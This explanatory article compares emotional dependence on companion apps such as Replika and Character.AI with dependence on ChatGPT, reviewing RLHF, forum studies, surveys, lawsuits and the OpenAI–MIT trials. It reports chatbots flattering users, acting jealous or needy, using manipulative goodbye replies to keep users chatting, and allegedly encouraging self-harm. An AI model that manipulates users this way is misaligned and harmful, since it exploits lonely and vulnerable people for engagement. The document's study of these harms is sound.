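# Emotional Dependence on General-Purpose AI Assistants and on Companion Apps

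## What separates a companion app from a general-purpose assistant, and what is emotional dependence?

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the feeling that one needs it, together with distress at being without it. It can arise with both companion apps and general-purpose assistants. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a chatbot that its maker sells for friendship, romance or role-play with a character. A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a chatbot that its maker offers for tasks of every kind. Both converse fluently in the first person, and people talk to both about their troubles. Arguments about chatbots and mental health often fail to distinguish the two, though their makers promise different things and earn money in different ways.

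### Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT

Replika came first, released by the American start-up Luka in November 2017. Luka's co-founder Eugenia Kuyda has said the idea grew out of a chatbot she made from the text messages of a friend who had died. Users answer questions about themselves, and the app tailors a companion to their answers. The free version offers this companion as a "friend", while paid tiers offer a "partner", "spouse", "sibling" or "mentor". Paying customers are therefore buying a different relationship rather than a more capable tool. Replika had about 2 million users in January 2018, 10 million five years later and more than 40 million in 2025.

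Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, engineers who had worked on Google's conversational model LaMDA, released Character.AI as a public beta in September 2022. Its users write characters, often borrowed from fiction or modelled on celebrities, and publish them for others to talk to. Some people use the site for text adventures or help with creative writing, so "companion" describes only some of its uses. Basic access is free, and in May 2023 the company added a $9.99 monthly subscription for faster replies and no waiting rooms. About 12 million people use it each month, for an average of 120 minutes a day, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

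Despite those hours, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported. In early December, the sale of the app still needed a judge's approval.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after Character.AI's beta and five years after Replika. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), whose lead authors work at OpenAI, describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as general-purpose tools for work, education and entertainment. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, business products, fees from developers who build on the models, and advertising as sources of income. The advertisements appear only on the Free and Go plans, according to Geo News'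 *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace weekly active users as the company's main measure of success. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* put the number of weekly active users at more than 1.2 billion, most of them on the free tier.

In 2022, it was roughly accurate to say that companion companies profited from attachment and assistant companies from usefulness. Advertising weakens that distinction, because someone who chats for an hour on a free plan can presumably see more advertisements than someone who asks one question and leaves. Subscriptions of either kind also depend on people coming back. Still, only the companion companies charge for the relationship itself, and their users have tended to stay longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors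 Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites a 2023 web-analytics estimate that people spent about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

The two definitions depend on what the maker sells, not on how people use it. A man who tells ChatGPT about his divorce every night is still using a general-purpose assistant, and a student who asks a Character.AI character for help with an essay is still using a companion app. Classifying by conversation instead would put both products in both categories, making it impossible to tell whether one type of product does more harm than the other.

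### How human feedback trains an assistant

ChatGPT and its rivals get much of their manner from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. This model can continue a document, but it answers questions unreliably. Developers usually train it on some examples of good answers before collecting people's judgements of its own answers.

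People see a prompt with two or more candidate replies and pick the one they prefer. From many thousands of these choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score. In the usual formulation, the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person would prefer one reply to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores two points higher than B, people should choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

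Finally, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers generally add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because without it the chatbot can start producing odd text that happens to score well.

The score is therefore a proxy for a person's approval of a reply when they read it. The basic procedure doesn't measure how that person is doing a month later, which is why researchers worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Companion apps can also learn from approval, so learning from ratings doesn't cleanly separate them from assistants. Character.AI lets users rate replies from one to four stars, and the ratings mainly influence the character in question but also affect the choice of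 replies across the service.

### Five conditions that can occur separately

In their glossary, Phang and colleagues define *affective use* as use that arises from emotional needs, such as seeking support, managing a mood or expressing oneself. The term describes a conversation and implies nothing about its effects. For example, someone who vents to a chatbot after a bad day at work has engaged in affective use, but may never think about it again.

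*Attachment* is a bond with a particular partner. An attached user is fond of a particular chatbot, turns to it for comfort and would miss it. Psychologists developed the idea for infants and their caregivers and later extended it to adult couples. Attachment between people is ordinary and mostly healthy. *Emotional dependence* goes further, because the user feels unable to do without the chatbot and suffers when it is unavailable. A person can be attached without being dependent, as when a close friend moves abroad and they feel sad but carry on.

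*Problematic use* is compulsive or excessive use that harms the user's life. It can occur without any feelings for the chatbot. A programmer who keeps opening an assistant until three in the morning and misses deadlines has problematic use, even if she would switch to a rival product tomorrow without regret. A widower who spends ten minutes a day with a companion app and neglects nothing, but is desperate at the thought of the service closing, is emotionally dependent, and measuring his screen time would not reveal it.

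*Loneliness* is the subjective feeling of isolation. It differs from how much a person socialises, since people can feel lonely in a busy household or content with one close friend.

Time spent is a poor substitute for any of these. Fang and colleagues point to research on video games in which the most involved players reported better psychosocial outcomes than lonely people who played casually. Usage figures alone are not enough to tell whether an app with high engagement (time spent, messages sent, return visits) is harming its users or is just good at what it does.

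### The four scales

In a 2025 randomised controlled trial, 981 people used ChatGPT over four weeks, and Fang and colleagues measured four outcomes by questionnaire: loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use. Including both loneliness and social contact let them separate feeling isolated from being isolated. They could also examine dependence and problematic use as two forms of unhealthy involvement, and how each relates to loneliness. They averaged each participant's answers within a scale, after reversing the scores for items worded in the opposite direction.

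| Outcome | Scale | Range | Sample item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, an eight-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1–4; higher is lonelier | How often do you feel you have nobody to go to? |
| Socialising | LSNS-6, the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale | 0–5; higher is more social | How many friends could you comfortably talk to about something private? |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale ("craving" subscale only) | 1–5; higher is more dependent | I could not cope if I could no longer use the chatbot. |
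| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1–5; higher is more problematic | I have tried to cut down on the chatbot and failed. |

These instruments are reasonable, but their wording limits what the scores can mean. The socialising scale asks how many relatives and friends participants had seen or heard from since the previous week, how many they could confide in, and how many they could call on for help. Each answer is scored from zero for none to five for nine or more. Someone who spends every evening with their spouse but has few other contacts can therefore score low. Friends can include online friends, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more time with people in person.

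The dependence measure needs the most careful interpretation. The trial's researchers took the Affective Dependence Scale, which was designed for relationships between people, and reworded it for a chatbot. They used only the part about craving, five statements about emptiness, need and the prospect of losing access. Phang and colleagues' glossary defines emotional dependence much more widely, including impaired autonomy and self-deception, which the five statements don't cover. Fang and colleagues also note that dependence on Replika often involves a belief that the chatbot has needs and emotions the user must look after. The statements omit this belief too, although it may be one of the clearest differences between loving a companion character and relying on an assistant.

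The statements are also strongly worded, and one includes the phrase "unbearable emptiness". A participant who fully agreed with one statement and fully disagreed with the other four would average 1.8 out of 5. The mean dependence score after the first week was 1.45, while mean loneliness at the start of the trial was 2.22 out of 4. Moderate loneliness was therefore common among people who showed little dependence. But a low dependence score is weak evidence that a person has no attachment, because a mild bond would hardly raise it.

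The dependence and problematic-use scales partly overlap. One of the eleven statements on the problematic-use scale is about anxiety or irritability when the chatbot is out of reach, which is close to the distress that defines dependence. Another is about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is a form of affective use. The two scores therefore correlate somewhat because the questions are similar. All four scales rely on self-report, and people who hide their chatbot use from their families may not be frank about it in a survey either.

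### What it means for a harm to "count against" the assistants

Some hold that releasing early RLHF assistants was low stakes because the models were weak. On this view, a chatbot that invented references and made arithmetic mistakes could not mount a serious cyberattack or design a pathogen. Its failures were mostly visible, and developers and the public learned from its release while mistakes still did little harm. This is a good argument about harms that require a capable model.

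Emotional dependence may not require a capable model. People were befriending Replika in 2018, on technology far cruder than anything behind ChatGPT. If a lonely person can become attached to a weak model, then a model's weakness is little reassurance about dependence. But Replika is a different product from a different company, so whether weak models are low-stakes depends partly on whether one counts harms from other companies' products, and on the purpose of counting them.

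A comparison with medicines helps. Suppose that one company's drug damages patients' livers, and that a second company sells a chemically related drug.

A death that followed months of conversation with a Character.AI character is not a harm that ChatGPT caused, unless someone can show that ChatGPT contributed to it. This distinction matters most if "low stakes" means that little harm in fact resulted. Dates matter too, because harm from a 2025 assistant bears only indirectly on a claim about the early assistants.

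Harms from companion apps can raise the estimated risk of general-purpose assistants, even if no assistant has yet hurt anyone. They should raise it more if dependence comes from features that both products share, such as constant availability and warm replies, than if it comes from features found only in companion apps, such as a romantic persona.

The second manufacturer is to blame if it knew of the danger, or should have known, and sold the drug without reasonable precautions. A company can therefore be to blame for a reckless release that happened to turn out well, and may not be to blame for harm it could not have foreseen. This makes the order of events important. Italy's data-protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, partly because of risks to emotionally vulnerable people. OpenAI could not have consulted that decision when it released ChatGPT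 just over two months earlier, but any company that launched or redesigned an assistant afterwards could have.

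## What harm has been documented on Replika and Character.AI?

Researchers have studied Replika more closely than Character.AI, partly because Replika users have discussed the app on public forums since 2017. The most serious claims about Character.AI come from lawsuits, and the best known of those ended without a trial.

### Replika users who felt that their chatbot needed them

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, examined posts from r/Replika, a Reddit forum with 36,800 members in late 2021. They searched it for words such as "lonely", "depressed" and "therapist". After discarding duplicates and posts unrelated to mental health, they had 582 posts by 500 usernames. The posts date from June 2017 to April 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

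They used grounded theory, a method that starts without a hypothesis. Two of the researchers read 90 posts and labelled each thing that happened in them, such as "Missing Replika" or "Replika making threats". They condensed these labels into just over 70 codes, which one of them applied to every post, and the team met weekly to compare notes and settle disagreements. The central idea they arrived at was emotional dependence, which they took to include continuing to use Replika even when it was making the user unhappy.

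Dependence on Replika seemed to come from three things in combination: users were short of support, Replika's replies at least partly supplied it, and Replika gave the impression of having feelings of its own. It sent messages that mentioned loneliness, family history and mental illness, and told users it had missed them. Some users then began to look after it. One felt guilty about neglecting their Replika, which they pictured waiting by the phone. Another couldn't bring themselves to delete a Replika they believed they had made depressed. Laestadius and colleagues call this role-taking, and argue that it distinguishes dependence on Replika from compulsive use of social media, where users don't worry about the app's feelings.

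Dependence also made Replika's faults more painful. The app sometimes changed the subject while people were describing their worries, and users posted screenshots of replies that endorsed suicide or self-harm. One user who was close to self-harm and had no one else to talk to wrote that the replies were making things worse. People described their Replikas as "clingy" or "toxic" but stayed with them. Users reported that Luka moved free features into its paid subscription in late 2020. Some who couldn't afford it wrote about losing their friend or partner, and some of them mentioned self-harm.

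The researchers analyzed posts and did not interview or survey users, so a survey would be better evidence of how common such experiences are. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, but the search terms selected people who were already writing about mental health, and the researchers could not check what they wrote. Most lonely users said they had been lonely before they tried Replika, so it is hard to tell how much of their distress the app caused. The study is much better evidence that this kind of dependence exists, and of what it is like, than of how common it is.

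It also ties role-taking to Replika's claims to have needs, which were a design choice. Other causes are less specific to companion apps. Laestadius told Scientific American that having one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries "an incredible risk of dependency", and ChatGPT is also available at all hours.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) gives examples of Replika expressing jealousy of users' human relationships and promising to do anything to make them stay. It is uncertain whether Replika is still so needy. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers gave simulated users a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend and collected 40 conversations. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's replies and caring in 20.7%, while anger, annoyance and nervousness were each below 1%. These results suggest a consistently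 warm partner, but the categories might miss a warm reply that also made the user feel guilty.

### Students who said Replika had kept them alive

A survey of students found much more positive results for the same app. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They contacted people at random from a list of the app's users in late 2021, and gave each respondent a $20 gift card for a questionnaire that took 40 to 60 minutes.

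Thirty of the students, or 3%, wrote without prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that on at least one occasion it was "almost certainly" the only thing that stopped them. About half of the students valued Replika as a friend who was always there and didn't judge them, 18.1% described something like therapy, and 23.6% described changes in how they behaved or thought, such as handling stress better. But 36.7% reported no benefit. Of the students outside the group of thirty, 23% said Replika had encouraged contact with other people, 8% said it had displaced that contact, and the rest mentioned neither.

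On a standard loneliness scale, 90% of these users counted as lonely and 43% as severely or very severely lonely, though 90% also felt they had medium to high support from others. Few complained about the app. One said they felt dependent on it for their mental health, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five said that paid upgrades could make its support unaffordable.

It is easy to read too much into the widely cited 3% figure, which is based on what students believed Replika had done for them. They may well be right, but the survey had no comparison group of similar students without the app, and a suicidal crisis can pass for other reasons. Replika at the time also referred anyone who used certain words about suicide or depression to crisis hotlines, so the hotlines may have helped some of these students. The survey required a month's use, which excluded people who had quit early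 after a bad experience, and it couldn't reach anyone who had died. Maples and colleagues acknowledge selection bias and ask for further study before anyone draws conclusions about efficacy. However, they didn't ask directly whether Replika had prevented a suicide attempt, so more than thirty students might have said yes if asked.

A chatbot that users find helpful in ordinary conversations may still fail to reply safely in an emergency. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* cites a test by Pichowicz and colleagues in which none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

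The survey and the forum study are consistent with each other. Laestadius and colleagues also found suicidal users who said Replika had helped them greatly, including one who called it a "lifeline". Because they searched for troubled posts, they were bound to find more harm than a survey of people who had kept using the app. Neither study shows whether Replika left its users better or worse off on average. Answering that would require trials that measure loneliness before and after use.

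### The removal of erotic role-play

Users who credited Replika with saving them and users who felt trapped by it all relied on Luka to keep their companions the same, but in February 2023 Luka changed them. On 3 February, the Italian data-protection authority issued an order that cited reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate material on the app. The order gave Luka 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all customers without warning them. Companions that used to flirt now answered advances with "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version.

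De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 Reddit posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. (Julian De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, is not Daniel de Freitas, the co-founder of Character.AI.) Software classified the emotional tone of each post. The daily average rose from about 23 negative and 24 positive posts before the update to about 141 negative and 60 positive posts after it. The share of negative posts did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

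Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts the software had labelled sad. In 60, the sadness was about changes to the user's Replika, and in 40 the user wrote as if they had lost their Replika altogether. The number of posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

The researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison can't establish cause, but the timing makes it hard to doubt that the update caused the anger. The evidence on mental health is weaker. It consists of 63 posts and no diagnoses, and a forum in uproar attracts its most upset members. Still, the moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

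To test causation, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Each person imagined an update and then rated how much they would mourn their original companion, on a scale up to 100. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold averaged 50.6, against 8.5 for those who imagined no change. The average for those who imagined a cold companion fell to 39.0 when the company in the story also offered to restore the original.

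In a later experiment with 302 users, some imagined an improved companion that could now hold conversations with thousands more people and was in love with more than 600 of them. They averaged 40.0, compared with 21.4 for those whose companion had only become better at language and 13.9 for those whose companion had stayed the same.

The experiments were randomised, but they measured reactions to a paragraph of fiction, and people aren't especially good at predicting their own grief. The same paper includes two surveys of Replika users. In one, 101 people recruited from forums felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. In the other, 120 people expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app, brand or car, but less than a pet. Members of fan forums are probably more attached than most customers.

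An earlier update, in December 2020, wiped users' shared history with their companions, and users mourned as well as complained. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) draws on r/Replika material that includes 866 records of frustration about lost continuity. Users protested in a similar way when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The 2023 case is awkward because Luka was responding to a regulator that wanted to protect vulnerable people. Once people have become attached, removing a risky feature can hurt them too, and letting them go back to it reduces that hurt but also restores the risk.

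### Replies that keep users from leaving

The best experimental evidence on companion apps concerns how they reply when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. In each of 200 trials per app, GPT-4o and the companion exchanged four pairs of messages, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye and recorded the reply. The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but no real users took part in these conversations.

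Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish and 374 among the 1,000 replies from the other five apps, or 37.4%. PolyBuzz had the highest rate at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant picked a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

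| Type of reply | What it does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Average seconds spent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user well | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
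| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | Acts out stopping the user from going | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Hinting at something more ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") was by far the most effective tactic. The paper's headline claim that manipulation raises engagement by up to 14 times comes from this tactic, which added about three messages and 82 seconds.

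Participants didn't report enjoying themselves more. Their answers suggested that they kept talking after a hint because they were curious, and replied curtly to the pushier messages because they were annoyed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated, often politely, that they wanted to go.

Two follow-up experiments make the hint look more worrying. In one, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't seem to require a bond with the chatbot. In the other, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it, but the hint did neither. A company that tunes its chatbot for engagement would therefore gain the most from the hint, which puts off the fewest customers.

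It is harder to estimate how often users receive these replies. In three other collections of chatbot conversations, the researchers found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If people say goodbye about as often on the five apps, a manipulative reply would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations, and more often in long ones, where goodbyes are more common.

The audit can't establish intent either. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character may grab users by the arm because the person who wrote it wanted it to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from the companies' instructions, comes from training, or wasn't designed at all. Flourish at least shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to stop them.

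None of these experiments measured emotional dependence, but they are good evidence that companion apps often produce the kind of reply that keeps people chatting after they meant to stop. The audit left out general-purpose assistants, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT produces such replies. But Jessie ran on one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, so these replies can keep people chatting when such a model delivers them in the role of a companion.

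### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of conversation with the app's characters. She alleged that the company had designed the product to draw children into intense relationships, and that a chatbot had encouraged her son to end his life. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders in 2024. A spokesman for Google has denied that it played any role in developing the products, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*.

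In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway decided that Garcia could treat the app as a product where her complaint concerned its design rather than ideas its characters expressed. The company had argued that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the Constitution, but Conway declined at that point to hold that it was speech. Her ruling made claims about chatbot design easier to bring, but it did not determine why Sewell died.

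No court decided that question. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and with the families in four other cases. A settlement without an admission neither establishes that a chatbot caused a death nor clears the company. Defendants settle when they expect to lose, but they also settle weak cases to avoid the expense and bad publicity of a trial. Five settlements don't necessarily show a pattern either, because a company that wanted to close the whole matter would settle the cases together whatever their individual merits.

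Sewell's death and his use of the app are facts, but the claim that the app contributed to his death remains an untested allegation. At a trial, the company's engineers could have testified under oath, and experts on both sides could have argued over how much the chats had contributed alongside everything else in his life. Without that evidence, the risk is harder to judge, including for the families who have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

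Between the ruling and the settlements, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the ban in October 2025 and completed it in late November. It shortened teenagers' daily chat time first, which may have spared some of them the sudden loss that Replika's users had gone through. WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reported that a company spokesperson described the ban as going "much further than the law requires". Companies restrict products for legal and commercial reasons as well as medical ones, so the ban is weak evidence that the chats were dangerous. It also doesn't protect adults, or teenagers who pass as adults.

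### Kentucky's lawsuit

After the ban and the settlements, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company over child safety* described the lawsuit as the first by a state against the company. Coleman's office linked the platform to at least two deaths, those of Sewell and of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. The complaint accuses the company of breaking state consumer-protection and data-protection laws, and alleges among other things that its chatbots posed as mental-health professionals to minors. Coleman wants the court to prohibit misleading practices and impose a penalty of $2,000 per count, according to WKMS. The company said it was disappointed that he had sued after months of regular communication.

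Unlike Garcia, Kentucky could win without proving that the app caused any particular death, because its case rests largely on how the company designed and promoted its product. A win for Kentucky would therefore be weaker evidence of causation than a verdict for Garcia would have been.

Kentucky had blacked out many of its specific allegations. On 7 October 2026 Coleman filed an unredacted version, which describes chatbots in 2025 insulting a user's appearance and encouraging people to harm or kill themselves. Some of the users were children, according to the filing. The Straits Times noted that the circumstances behind the chats were unclear. If investigators deliberately provoked the replies, the chats show what the system can produce, but not what it told ordinary users. It is harder to attribute one item to investigators: in March 2025, well before the state sued, a user emailed the company's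 help centre to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked their mental illness and told them to kill themselves. This is one person's account, but if the email is genuine, the company had been told about the problem.

Much of what Kentucky alleges isn't emotional dependence. A chatbot that tells an unhappy child to hurt themselves could do damage in a first conversation, before any attachment forms. Dependence would make the harm worse, as it did for the Replika users who kept going back to a companion that upset them. But a company could stop its characters from sounding needy and still have this problem.

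## What did the 2025 OpenAI–MIT studies of ChatGPT find?

Researchers had better data on ChatGPT than on Replika or Character.AI because OpenAI could analyse millions of its users' conversations and set up accounts for an experiment that randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab worked together on both studies and published the results in March 2025. Phang and colleagues reported the conversation analysis and summarised the experiment, which Fang and colleagues described in full.

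OpenAI had a large part in this research on its own product. Its staff analysed the conversations, built the software that classified them, and consulted the MIT researchers about the survey questions. The two teams designed, ran and analysed the experiment together. Both papers came out as preprints, before peer review. The teams registered the experiment's main questions in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards, and some of the published findings are unflattering to ChatGPT. OpenAI released the classifiers' instructions for others to reuse, but outsiders can't check the labels against the original conversations, which the researchers didn't store.

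### How software looked for emotion in conversations

To avoid having staff read private conversations, Phang and colleagues had a language model analyze them. They wrote 25 questions, which they call classifiers, for the model to answer about a conversation. Five are broad, and ask whether the conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, poor self-esteem or possible dependence on the chatbot. If the model answers yes to a broad question, it then answers the narrower questions linked to that one. Twelve of these concern the user's messages, such as whether the user is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Six concern the chatbot's replies, including whether it calls the user "honey" or makes clingy demands. The last two concern a user's message and the chatbot's reply together.

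The model made roughly 36 million of these judgements on more than 3 million conversations, but the size of the sample doesn't make the individual labels accurate. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of examples from inside the company, and they analysed only conversations in English. Some of the questions are also easy to answer with a yes. The instructions for spotting affectionate language give "Thank you for being here" as an example, which could be ordinary politeness. The researchers treat the labels as a rough description of how people talk to ChatGPT rather than a precise account of any one conversation.

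The researchers compared the classifiers' labels with survey answers from about 400 users. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations in which the classifiers detected affection or support-seeking. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but it doesn't show that a person whose conversations look "potentially dependent" would be distressed without ChatGPT.

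### Heavy users of voice mode

The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to produce more emotional use than text. Starting in late 2024, they selected the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages on a given day, then added anyone new who reached the top 1,000 on later days. They compared these heavy users with a random sample of users of the same mode.

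In November 2024 a pop-up invited members of both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions. There were 4,076 replies, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the comparison group. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group called it a friend. The survey may well have missed some of the most devoted users, because people chose whether to answer and the pop-up appeared on ChatGPT's website, while the voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

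Heavy users differed from other users more in their conversations than in their survey answers. Every classifier flagged heavy users' conversations more often, and a few did so more than twice as often, including those for pet names and for demands by the chatbot.

To see how emotional use varied among heavy users, Phang and colleagues analyzed the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, most of these users had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged, if any. The rates rose sharply only in the top tenth of users, and a small number had more than half of their conversations flagged by a classifier.

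The data support the researchers' own wording, that a small number of users account for a "disproportionate share" of affective use. They don't show that a tenth of ChatGPT's users produce most of its emotional conversation. The researchers ranked people separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for loneliness. They also ranked people by the share of their own conversations that triggered the classifier, not by their share of everyone's emotional conversations. And the 6,000 people in the sample were already unusual, since ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time and most of them had no chance of being included.

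People who had written custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to behave, triggered the classifiers for emotional use at similar rates to people who hadn't. So emotional use doesn't seem to come mainly from a few customers who used that feature to turn ChatGPT into a companion, although they could have done so in their conversations instead.

The researchers also followed heavy users for about three months. For each person who had used the voice mode on at least 14 days, they fitted a trend line to how emotional the conversations were. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a minority sloped upwards. Nobody can tell from these records whether using ChatGPT made those people's conversations more emotional or whether something had gone wrong in their lives.

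### The four-week trial

The experiment could collect information that OpenAI's usage records lacked. The researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, a service that finds study participants, and paid $100 to each of the 981 who completed the study. Each person got a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired, and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

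The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of daily task. One version was text only. The other two offered voice mode, with hidden instructions that made one voice more engaging than usual and the other more distant and professional. Some people received personal prompts each day, such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory." Others received non-personal prompts, such as "Help me learn how to save money and budget effectively." The rest could talk about whatever they liked. The groups averaged 109 people, and the smallest had 99.

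The groups were less distinct in practice than in design, because people in the voice groups could still type and everyone could keep using the account for any purpose after the daily task. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and participants couldn't choose which of two voices they heard. Phang and colleagues suspect that assigning topics and voices reduced emotional use, because people normally enter such conversations by choice.

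A bigger worry is that more than 60% of the people recruited didn't complete the study. Randomisation makes groups comparable at the start, but that can change if different kinds of people leave each group. For example, people who disliked discussing their feelings with a chatbot might have quit the personal group but stayed in the budgeting group. The groups were similar in size at the end, which is mildly reassuring, but they could still have contained different kinds of people.

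Participants reported their loneliness and social contact before the trial began, but first answered the dependence and problematic-use questions after a week. If someone became dependent in the first few days, their baseline would already include that dependence. The trial also lasted only a month, which is short compared with how long some people have used Replika.

### What the trial found

By the end, participants were on average less lonely than at the start, but they socialised less. The main comparisons between groups had mixed results. The table lists the statistically significant differences that the two papers report, with a dash where their summaries give none.

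| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either voice against text, allowing for time spent | Lower | – | Lower | Lower |
| Neutral voice against text, among people who used it longer | – | Lower | – | Higher |
| Personal prompts against no prompts, allowing for time spent | Higher | – | Lower | Lower |
| Non-personal prompts against no prompts, among heavy users | – | – | Higher | – |
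| More time spent, whatever the group | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |

The differences in the first four rows are fragile. The benefits of voice shrank with heavier use, as did the differences between personal prompts and no prompts. Fang and colleagues' appendix also reports a mixed model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same person, which shows no significant effect of version or task. If the engaging voice or the personal prompts had strong effects within a month, those effects should have been easier to detect.

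In the trial, the engaging voice showed more affective cues than the neutral one, as instructed, but the people talking to it didn't clearly show more themselves. Participants who already had high dependence or problematic-use scores after the first week improved more with the engaging voice than with text. This suggests that a more personable assistant isn't necessarily worse for vulnerable users, although the result comes from a subgroup in a trial with many comparisons.

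Those participants could be expected to improve somewhat anyway. People who answer a questionnaire on a bad day will usually score better the next time, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. In the trial, high scores on all four outcomes tended to fall and low scores tended to rise. Regression to the mean can't by itself explain why one version of ChatGPT did better than another, but it makes a fall in a high score weak evidence that ChatGPT helped.

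Time spent using ChatGPT had the most consistent association with bad outcomes. Most people used it for little more than the required 140 minutes, while a few used it far longer. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by time spent, the heaviest users had become less sociable and more dependent, and their use had become more problematic. The researchers didn't describe the same trend for loneliness in this breakdown, but the regressions linked longer use with greater loneliness.

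### How large the association was

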